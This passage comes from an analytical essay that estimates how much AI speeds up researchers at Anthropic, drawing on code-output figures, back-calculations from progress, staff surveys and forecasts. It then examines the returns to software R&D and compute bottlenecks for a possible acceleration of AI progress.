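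Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI doesn't help with the other half, and that they divide their time to get the most research done. If code and other work combine by the Cobb-Douglas formula, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how well extra code can replace other work. Kwa's answer is that the amount of code already reflects this. If M is the increase in code, g the speedup on coding, U the researcher uplift and σ the elasticity of substitution, then

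M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend fewer hours coding, so they would produce eight times the code only if AI had made coding enormously faster. If it is a good substitute, they spend more hours coding, and a smaller speedup is enough. The first four columns of this table show that the two effects nearly cancel. The last column applies the same formula to the figure of 45.

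| Elasticity | Coding speedup needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift at 8 times | Uplift at 45 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 | 12.2 |

The estimate of U is stable at M = 8 partly by luck. Kwa shows that a small change in σ away from 1 makes no difference to U when M is e², about 7.4, which is very close to 8. At M = 45, U depends heavily on σ, so uplift is much harder to infer from the newer figure than from the older one, even if both count the same thing.

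The result is also sensitive to the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa picked half because it was roughly the median of what people said was reasonable. A share of 0.3 gives an uplift of 1.9, and a share of 0.7 gives 4.3. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, uplift exceeds 2 only if coding took more than a third of their time.

AI probably speeds up writing low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, where mistakes do more harm. Kwa also models this, assuming for example that AI makes writing low-stakes code 9.4 times faster and high-stakes code 2.1 times faster. The uplift is then between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on how much of the coding was low-stakes before AI. Kwa settles on about 2.5. If AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times faster, the Cobb-Douglas figure would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

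### Whether the extra code is worth anything

These calculations treat a line of code in 2026 as equal to a line in 2023, which Kwa acknowledges may be wrong. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, the ten developers who completed tasks in both conditions wrote about 1.83 times as much code with AI (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing the increase to 8 times as much code by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much, and the model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

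Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two. AI already wrote most of the code by the end of 2025, when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and newer models don't seem much wordier. Even if that whole 2.5-fold rise were padding and all the growth since then were real, the real increase would be 3.2-fold and the Cobb-Douglas uplift about 1.8.

Some of the extra code also goes into "Cadillac tasks". Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. If people choose their tasks sensibly, such code must have some value. Someone who spends an hour on work that AI makes 25 times faster must expect to get at least as much from it as from an hour of ordinary work. That hour produces what would take 25 hours by hand, so the output of each of those 25 hours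 must be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as that of an hour of ordinary work. But people may not choose sensibly, because writing code with agents can be fun and managers can easily see how much code someone has produced.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush, who co-wrote METR's trials of programmers, accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but objects to relying so much on one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy, and about half of what remains after correcting for that has very little value, useful code has increased only about 2.7-fold, which gives an uplift of 1.6. Rush also thinks Kwa gives too little weight to whose code Anthropic is counting. Much of the new code may belong to products such as Claude Code, which earn money but don't necessarily speed up research.

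The GitHub data are another reason for caution. Demirer and colleagues found that interactive agents increased lines of code 8.4-fold, almost exactly Anthropic's figure, while releases rose by only 20%. Kwa's simplest formula would give those developers an uplift of 2.9. Releases are a harsh measure for research code, which doesn't have to become a release, but the data show that an eightfold increase in code can come with only a small increase in finished work.

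Anthropic could narrow the range with little effort by taking samples of code written by people and by AI, having a model remove every unnecessary line, and comparing how much is left. It could also report what share of their time researchers now spend coding, which would help estimate the elasticity.

### Working back from the pace of progress

Cotra starts from METR's estimate of a doubled pace and assumes that AI caused the doubling. The calculation has three steps.

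The first step is to convert the speedup in overall progress into a speedup in software progress, since faster researchers don't add training compute. If algorithms account for a share s of normal progress, and overall progress becomes A times as fast, algorithms must improve (A − (1 − s))/s times as fast. For overall progress to become twice as fast, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast if s is two thirds, or 3 times as fast if s is half. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI caused.

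The second step converts the required speedup in software progress into a required increase in labor. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of labor, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster requires 4 to 9 times as much labor.

The third allows for problems getting harder, which raises Cotra's estimate to about 10, though Cotra calls this very uncertain. If software progress must be 2.5 times as fast, the starting estimate is 6.25, and it rises to 10 if the same pace requires only about 26% more combined labor and compute.

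Ten times as many researchers would give an uplift of less than 10, because they would get in each other's way and duplicate work. Adding six agent-hours to each employee-hour therefore doesn't imply an uplift of 7.

The second step depends heavily on labor's exponent, as this table shows. It leaves out the adjustment for harder problems.

| Labor's exponent | Uplift needed for software 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
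|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

Anthropic has implied a lower exponent than any of these. In its system card for Mythos, it reported an uplift of about 4 and estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that, or about 40. If 40 times the labor makes software improve 2.5 times as fast, labor's exponent is about 0.25. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who proposed 0.55, thinks an uplift of about 5 would be enough to double overall progress.

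Cotra's calculation also assumes that experiment compute kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute to match. If compute rose by the same factor as labor, an uplift of only 2.5 would make software improve 2.5 times as fast. On this account, AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%, instead of METR's 80%.

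### Whether the two methods agree

Kwa's 2.5 and Cotra's 10 are estimates for different times. Kwa's is for the second quarter of 2026, and Cotra's is for November, after code output had risen further.

A fairer comparison covers METR's whole window, from October 2025 to October 2026. Kwa's Cobb-Douglas formula converts the four quarterly code figures into uplifts of 1.6, 2.4, 2.8 and 6.7, which average 3.4. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it contributes a factor of 1.74. Software must then improve about 2.1 times as fast, which requires an uplift of 3.9 with Greenblatt's exponent.

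The two estimates agree more closely than the evidence justifies. The code average depends heavily on the third quarter, without which it would be 2.3. It also assumes that none of the code is padding, and if half of it were, the four-quarter average would drop to 2.4. For the other method, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the acceleration implies a required uplift of 1.7 to 7.9, before any allowance for harder problems. The two methods don't contradict each other, but they would have agreed about as well if the true uplift had been 2 or 6.

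### What staff say about their own uplift

Cotra points out that an uplift of 10 is close to the figure of about 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report with internal models. Earlier surveys gave lower numbers. When Anthropic asked 16 staff about Opus 4.6, their estimates ranged from 1.3 to 8, with a median of 2. The figure for Mythos a few months later was 4.

Another survey makes 12 hard to accept as an average for the whole company. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked people how long tasks well suited to AI take with it. Among Anthropic staff, 59% said a quarter of the time needed without AI or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. The other 41% of staff therefore reported a speedup below 4 even on suitable tasks, and their uplift over the whole job should be lower still. Researchers may gain more than their colleagues, and the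 people who reported 12 may have been thinking of the speed of their work rather than its value. METR (2026) considers the value closer to a true multiplier on an employee's work.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains in detail what was wrong with the Opus 4.6 survey. The survey question METR considered most important was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. This question was not about speed. The most skeptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a respondent who put the chance at 45% had to give the same answer as one who put it at zero.

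The wording also favored finding the model less capable. Staff read in the introduction that the survey would help rule a high capability level in or out, and the table containing the main question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 initially gave an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected to Anthropic counting that as a no. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed people hard to change their answers, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

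Two of METR's three objections apply fully to self-reported uplift. Sixteen people is a small sample, and METR's own trial had shown how badly people can misjudge AI's effect on their work. The objection about leading wording doesn't apply, because the wording about replacing a researcher would make AI look weaker, whereas the usual worry about uplift is that people exaggerate it. METR recommended larger samples, neutral wording and letting people answer with any percentage.

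### Extrapolating uplift

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use uplift to forecast when AI will automate coding. Their target is an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their simple model covers coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and assumes that the gain above 1 grows exponentially:

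uplift after t months = 1 + (current uplift − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here d is the doubling time in months. The formula subtracts 1 from each uplift to get the gain, because people with a useless tool still work at their normal speed, which is an uplift of 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. A current uplift of 4 instead of 2 would bring the date forward by about eight months.

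The doubling time is based largely on Anthropic's staff surveys, in which coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain (uplift minus 1) therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthens it further to 5 months, partly out of deference to other researchers' impressions.

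They argue that exaggeration by staff shouldn't matter much unless it is getting worse. That is true if staff always overstate the gain by the same proportion, but not if they overstate their speed by the same amount. If both survey figures were too high by 0.2, the true gain rose from 0.05 to 2.8 and doubled every 1.2 months. Because the first measurement is so close to 1, a small error in it can greatly change the trend.

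The starting value of 2 is also hard to reconcile with the other estimates. On Kwa's assumptions, an eightfold increase in code implies that AI made coding about 8 times faster if the elasticity is 1, and nearly 5 times faster if it is 2. Kokotajlo's figure could be right only if most of the extra code had little value. The model would predict a coding uplift of about 2.5 for November, but Cotra's calculation requires an uplift of at least 4 for the whole job, and AI helps with most of that job less than it helps with coding.

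### Which estimates are independent

Kwa's estimate uses counts of code, and Cotra's uses METR's estimate, whose public evidence is mainly benchmark scores. An error in one set of data wouldn't cause a matching error in the other, so the rough agreement between Kwa and Cotra is some evidence for their estimates. But both sets of data come from Anthropic's internal records.

The forecast by Lifland and colleagues is not a third independent estimate. For the current uplift, Kokotajlo drew on Anthropic's survey figure of 4, Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for all research labor, and METR's late 2025 trial, which he used as a lower bound. Greenblatt also helped Cotra with modeling, and Kwa uses Greenblatt's exponent to convert researcher uplift into faster progress. If that exponent is wrong, several published estimates are wrong in the same direction.

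Staff reports are a different kind of evidence, but they are probably not independent of the rest, since people at Anthropic can see how much code their colleagues produce and how well new models score. Their answer of 12 is close to the estimate of 10, but that estimate depends on labor's exponent being near 0.5. With an exponent of 0.7, Cotra's method would give 2.7 to 4.8 before allowing for harder problems, and the staff would seem to be exaggerating.

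With the 0.55 exponent and algorithms responsible for two thirds of progress, Greenblatt's estimated uplift of 1.7 makes AI progress about 1.2 times as fast. That is consistent with the speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected this year, according to Mowshowitz. METR's central estimate of 2 is too high to fit, so either researchers gained much more from AI than Greenblatt thought, or something besides their labor, such as extra experiment compute, contributed more.

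## Estimating returns to research effort

Even a large researcher uplift may not keep progress speeding up, because each improvement in AI makes it a more useful researcher but also uses up one of the easier discoveries. The returns to research effort, r, measure the first effect relative to the second. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Estimates of r for chips, chess programs and AI fall on both sides of 1.

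### The growth equation

Most estimates use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. With A for software efficiency and E for research effort, it is

growth rate of A = c × A^(−b) × E^l

Here c is a constant, and b sets how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better. The exponent l sets how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. It is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

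If A grows at a steady rate, the right-hand side must stay constant, so the rise in E^l has to cancel the fall in A^(−b). That happens when l times the growth rate of E equals b times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives

r = l/b = growth rate of A / growth rate of E

When effort grows at a constant percentage rate, cumulative effort doubles as often as yearly effort, so this is the same r as before. If efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

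If AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing power, E doubles whenever A does. Replacing E with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(l − b). As the software improves, progress speeds up if l is larger than b, which means r is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

If l = 0.6 and A doubles ten times, efficiency and effort both grow 1,024-fold. At r = 1.2, b is 0.5, and improvements are so much harder to find that keeping the original pace takes 322 times the original effort. AI has increased effort by more than that, so progress is twice as fast as it was at the start. At r = 0.8, b is 0.75, and keeping the original pace takes about 5,800 times the effort, so progress slows to about a third of its original rate.

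| r | Pace after ten doublings (l = 0.6) | Time for all ten, if the first takes a month | Pace after ten doublings (l = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.002 | 49 years | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 17 months | 0.59 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months | 1 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 7.5 months | 1.4 |
| 3.6 | 20 | 3.7 months | 4.5 |

The value of l determines how quickly the pace changes but doesn't affect the threshold. A value of 0.3 is more realistic if experiment compute can't grow, since extra researchers then have to share the same machines.

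The equation can't hold forever when r is above 1. At r = 1.2 and l = 0.6, each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 15 months. Software must have some limit, and r has to fall as software approaches that limit.

### Chips

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) contains the best-known measurements of returns to research. For chips, it measures output by Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip about every two years. It measures effort by dividing the total research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment makers by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

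The number of chip researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the growth rate of transistor counts hardly changed. Each doubling of transistor counts therefore took 18 times as many researchers by the end. But r, the number of times transistor counts double for each doubling of research effort, was still about 5, because transistor counts doubled about 21 times and research effort only about four times.

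The estimate of r depends on which firms' research is counted. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that were for semiconductors, effort rose only 8-fold, which makes r about 7. Intel's own effort rose 347-fold, which would make r about 2.5. But Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its growth greatly overstates the growth of the whole field.

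Chips also have an unusually high r. The same method gives about 0.3 for the US economy as a whole and 0.14 for one measure of corn yields. If AI research resembled most of the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied, automating it would produce a burst of progress that soon faded.

Even the high figure for chips doesn't mean that AI-assisted chip design would be self-reinforcing. Doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't double the amount of chip research, and better chips take years to reach the people designing the next ones.

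### Chess and other software

Software is a closer match for AI research, and computer chess has the best data. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They converted gains in its playing strength into efficiency by estimating how much extra computing would have produced the same gains, with about 99 rating points counting as one doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests per day that contributors ran on proposed changes.

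Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and testing grew 23% a year, and dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4. But that shortcut assumes steady growth. If testing had stayed constant, Stockfish would still have improved, and dividing by zero growth would make the returns look infinite. Erdil and colleagues therefore fitted the full equation to 255 measurements of the program's strength. They got l = 0.39 and b = 0.48, which makes r about 0.83, slightly below 1, with a standard error of 0.15.

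A value above 1 is still possible for chess. The number of tests may be a poor measure of effort, since it reflects available computing power as well as people's ideas. Contributors may also run more tests when the program is improving quickly, in which case some of the apparent effect of testing on progress is an effect of progress on testing.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress. They measured effort by counting the authors of relevant papers.

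| Field | Measure of progress | Estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Stockfish's strength over time | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Computer vision | Training efficiency doubled every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Efficiency in using training examples doubled every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (logic problems) | Efficiency doubled every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
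| Linear programming (optimization) | Efficiency doubled every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

A single average can't determine the equation's parameters, so the last four estimates also depend on what Erdil and colleagues assumed before looking at the data. Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and the evidence for it is weak. Its two-year doubling time comes from combining the usual doubling time for hardware with a statement that software had contributed at least as much as hardware.

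Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the most weight to the chess estimate for this reason. It also points out that the threshold of 1 applies to the efficiency of running AI, which determines how many AI researchers can run on the same hardware. The vision estimate measures the efficiency of training models, and the reinforcement-learning estimate measures how many examples they need. Both may improve at different rates from the efficiency of running a model.

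### How Forethought arrived at 1.2

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used estimates like these to argue that AI progress could accelerate after AI takes over the research, even without more computing power. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, extends that argument with a simulation that starts from the estimate for computer vision and adjusts it five times.

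| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Computer vision, as measured | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces smarter models, not just cheaper ones (doubles r) | 2.8 |
| Models also improve after their main training, for example through fine-tuning | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer move to ever-larger hardware | 1.7 |
| AI developers use up some of the easier improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

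Forethought had to adjust r for hardware indirectly. Epoch AI had found that vision software doubled in efficiency every 9 months. OpenAI had found a doubling time of 16 months by measuring progress toward a fixed level of performance, which excludes gains from moving to larger systems. Forethought therefore multiplied r by 9/16.

The final r is 1.2, and every adjustment changes r by more than the 0.2 difference between that figure and 1. For example, the first adjustment converts smarter models into an equivalent number of extra AI researchers. Small machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Forethought chose 2. With the other adjustments unchanged, using 1.7 would reduce the final r to about 1.02, and using 2.5 would raise it to 1.5.

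Forethought allows for this uncertainty by using a range of starting values for r from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three on either side of 1.2. The range is a judgment, not a statistical confidence interval. The simulation spreads probability evenly across it on a logarithmic scale, which gives a 58% chance that r starts above 1.

In the simulation, r then falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to those limits. Forethought's median estimate is that the limits are eleven tenfold efficiency gains away, so progress would speed up for a little under two of those gains and then slow down.

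Even if r is below 1, full automation could speed up software progress substantially, because r affects how long the speed-up lasts more than whether it happens. Forethought assumes that full automation first makes software progress about eight times as fast. If r were 0.8 and l were 0.3, progress would still be a bit under five times the old pace after ten doublings. The simulation gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would.

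### What counts as research effort

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that historical data can't settle the question, partly because nobody knows how much effort went into AI software. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of the network and owe a lot to research on images. Counting people and machines at one company misses what it learned from academia. If academic research grew more slowly than the company's effort, total effort did too, and the true r is higher than the company's figures imply.

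The paper applies both approaches to language models. Counting papers gives an r clearly above 1. The second approach uses growth at OpenAI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, with compute spending growing about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. Weighting compute at two thirds and staff at one third, combined effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Assuming software efficiency tripled each year, r is about 0.96.

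That figure applies when staff and compute grow together. If AI adds labor while experiment compute stays fixed, effort grows only a third as fast under these weights, and r falls to 0.32. Forethought's reduction for fixed experiment compute is much smaller, from 4 to 3, which is one reason its final estimate is higher.

### How fast software is improving

The rate of software progress is at least as uncertain as the amount of research effort. Researchers usually measure it by how much less computing power it takes each year to train a model of a given ability. To do this, they need to know how much computing power developers used, which developers often don't publish, and they need a test that works for both old and new models.

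Epoch AI reviewed the published estimates and found central figures from 3-fold to about 20-fold a year. Its own best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Extrapolating from a single pair of models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If compute efficiency rose fivefold every month, it would rise 244-million-fold in a year.

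Combining different rates of progress with Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI's effort shows how much this matters.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r if labor and compute grow together | r if only labor grows |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 | 1.13 |

The values in both columns range from below 1 to above 1, so even with perfect data on research effort, we couldn't tell whether progress accelerates. Replacing an assumed 3-fold gain with Epoch AI's best guess also roughly doubles any estimate of r.

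There is a strong argument for moving the estimates back down, because some improvements save more computing power in larger models. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM in one small test, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the compute. A company that trains a larger model gets more benefit from an old discovery, and the usual measurements count this as new software progress. If the gain came from a bigger training budget, crediting it to researchers makes the estimate of r too high.

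Epoch AI notes that if the same trend held up to the largest training runs of recent years, the Transformer would be over 20,000 times as efficient as the older design. But the largest experiments were about 100,000 times smaller than those runs, so that number is very uncertain. Some other gains probably came from better training data, and these may not depend on scale in the same way. Epoch AI considers a self-sustaining acceleration in software less likely than it did before the review, though still possible.

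### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill conclude that new experiments would now help more than further analysis of the same data. They also doubt the growth equation, which Jones designed for economies where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. The equation doesn't limit how much work can happen at once, so with enough researchers it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes, even though they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

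They propose three kinds of experiment:

- *Separating data from algorithms.* Researchers could train models on old and new data, using old and new methods, and see which change saves more compute. If most progress comes from better data, Ho and Whitfill would consider runaway progress less likely, though AI might also learn to produce better data.
- *Randomizing compute budgets.* Similar researchers would get different amounts of computing power, and the organizers would measure how much each group improved the software.
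- *Testing small discoveries at larger scales.* If methods that work in small models usually work in large ones, researchers can make progress with cheap experiments.

Few organizations could afford the last experiment, because testing a method at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model.

These experiments would improve the assumptions behind r, but a test with AI agents could measure it directly. A laboratory could give teams of 1, 4, 16 and 64 agents the same model to improve and the same experiment compute, then follow them for several months. Comparing teams at the same level of efficiency would show how much extra agents help (l), and tracking how much each team slows down as its software improves would show b.

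Historical data can rarely separate the two. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data on the US economy are worth only about three independent observations for this purpose, because productivity and research effort rose so closely together. The test with agents would cover only one narrow problem, but it could be repeated on others.

### The case for compounding

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic led several forecasters to revise their views. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project are the most confident, and expect AI progress to build on itself within about a year. They all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they roughly mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without it. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform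 top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on knowing r. Even if progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating again, extending the trend in models' research judgment implies a superhuman researcher by about the end of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its work it has automated gives late 2027, and extending its staff's estimates of their own uplift gives mid-2028. If better AI speeds up research, these dates would be earlier. Lifland and colleagues also infer that each extra point on the capability index now adds more to research productivity than earlier points did, as would be expected in the early stages of compounding.

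Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also expects very rapid progress very soon.

However, these methods all rely on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They also forecast when AI will be able to take over research, whereas r determines how progress changes after that. While AI's share of the work is still rising, progress can speed up at any value of r because effort grows faster than software efficiency, but this source of acceleration ends once AI does all the work.

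### Three links in the feedback

Davidson finds that the new evidence only moderately favors an acceleration that continues after full automation, and says it "could still go either way". Davidson divides the feedback into three links and asks how much stronger each now appears.

- *From better models to more research labor.* This link looks much stronger. Models gained about two years' worth of progress at the old rate, and the amount of useful AI labor grew far more than Davidson would have expected from that.
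- *From more labor to more total research effort.* This link looks slightly stronger. Progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labor is almost useless on its own. But a shortage of compute could still limit progress at several times today's pace.
- *From more effort to better models.* This link looks a bit stronger, because some of the recent progress probably came from improvements being easier to find.

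Six days earlier, Davidson had written that the evidence ruled out strong forms of the compute bottleneck. The later version is rightly more cautious, because nobody outside Anthropic can check how much experiment compute its researchers gained.

The growth equation assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles the research labor available. If better models are also smarter, a doubling might be worth 1.5 doublings of labor. The threshold then applies to 1.5 times r, so a field with an r of 0.8 would accelerate as if r were 1.2. But Forethought's estimate of 1.2 already allows for smarter models, so applying this adjustment to it would count the benefit twice.

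Davidson also argues that if extra AI labor didn't cause the recent acceleration, the same research effort must have produced more progress than before, unless Anthropic's hiring or the growth of its experiment compute also sped up. These higher returns would strengthen the link from effort to better models, but they may not last if they came from the early, easy gains of reinforcement learning.

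### The case for harder problems absorbing the gain

The opposite view is that faster progress will soon lead to harder problems. Bloom and colleagues found that research had become harder in nearly every field they measured, and the software field with the best data has an r slightly below 1. Estimates of r from past data may also be too high for the future, because AI-assisted researchers are using up easy discoveries faster than people did alone.

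Suppose software efficiency improves tenfold in a year. Keeping the same pace would then take about 7 times as much research effort if r is 1.2, and about 18 times as much if r is 0.8. At OpenAI, staff and compute together grew only about threefold a year, so AI would have to provide most of the increase. A tenfold gain in efficiency lets the same machines do ten times as much research, which is enough if r is 1.2 but not if r is 0.8.

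This argument is strongest when computing power is fixed. If the number of machines available to run AI researchers also tripled that year, AI's research effort would rise thirtyfold, and progress would speed up even at r = 0.8 for as long as the machines kept multiplying. There is also little sign of a slowdown so far. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted much of the supporting evidence.

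Another year of data on the pace of progress probably won't settle the dispute. After a year, progress would be about 26% faster if r is 1.2 and about 29% slower if r is 0.8, assuming fixed computing power, l = 0.6 and a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency. METR's estimate of the current acceleration runs from 1.3 to 3, a range far too wide to reveal such a change. If full automation made software progress eight times as fast, the two cases would look very different within three to eight months, but AI would already be doing all the research by then.

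## Testing whether compute is the limit

Full automation would give a laboratory far more research labor but no more compute for experiments. If labor and experiment compute are strong complements, adding labor alone soon stops helping, however capable the AI researchers are. Progress would then slow even if r were well above 1, because research effort would stop growing.

A shortage of training compute could also slow progress. If some improvements help only very large models, a laboratory has to keep training larger models to benefit from its own research.

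### How high the ceiling is

When compute is fixed, p is below 0, and labor and compute have equal weights, the constant-elasticity formula limits research effort to 2^(−1/p) times its starting level. At p = −0.2, an elasticity of substitution of 0.83, the limit is 2^5, or 32. The limit falls sharply at lower elasticities.

| Elasticity | p | Effort with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labor |
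|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −3 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

An elasticity of substitution between compute and labor slightly below 1 would still allow a large speedup. At 0.5, a laboratory would get most of the possible speedup from its first tenfold increase in labor.

These are also limits on the pace of progress if the pace is proportional to effort. With l = 0.6, to allow for duplicated work, 32 times the effort makes progress only 8 times as fast. Giving compute two thirds of the weight, as in the earlier calculation for OpenAI, lowers the limit on effort at p = −0.2 from 32 to 7.6.

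The elasticity also determines whether an acceleration can sustain itself on fixed compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu derive the conditions in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, where r measures the returns to research when labor and compute grow together. If the elasticity is above 1, the usual threshold of r = 1 applies. If it is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 divided by labor's weight, so the threshold is 2 when labor and compute have equal weights. If it is below 1, an acceleration can last only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

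Interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked five AI researchers in March 2024 about a more realistic scenario, in which AI does all the research and compute keeps growing at its usual rate. In the formula, tripling compute triples the limit on research effort, so a laboratory at the limit could still increase its effort, but only as fast as it added compute.

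### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu also made a first estimate of the elasticity for AI research, using the way companies respond to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute should buy much more compute per researcher. Their model assumes that companies minimize costs, which gives

compute per researcher = constant × (wage / price of compute)^σ

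where σ is the elasticity. If the relative price of compute falls tenfold, compute per researcher should rise 1.8-fold at an elasticity of 0.25, tenfold at 1 and a hundredfold at 2.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labor and compute was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies that the two are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run on models close in size to its largest. The estimate fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra labor adds nothing without more experiments.

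The same purchases can give both answers. Suppose the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages while the largest models grow to need 1,000 times as much compute, and a company buys 1,000 times as much compute per researcher. Measured in units of compute, the elasticity is 3, because 1,000 is 10 cubed. But a full-size experiment now costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and the company still runs the same number per researcher, so the elasticity measured in experiments is 0.

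The right answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. The first version treats all compute as equally useful, while the second assumes that useful experiments grow in size with the largest models.

The second estimate has a serious weakness because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, so the estimate reflects only changes in staff numbers. The ratio is also in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its 2024 research and training compute on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't change the elasticity if the true ratio was constant,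 but it would if the true ratio rose or fell over the decade.

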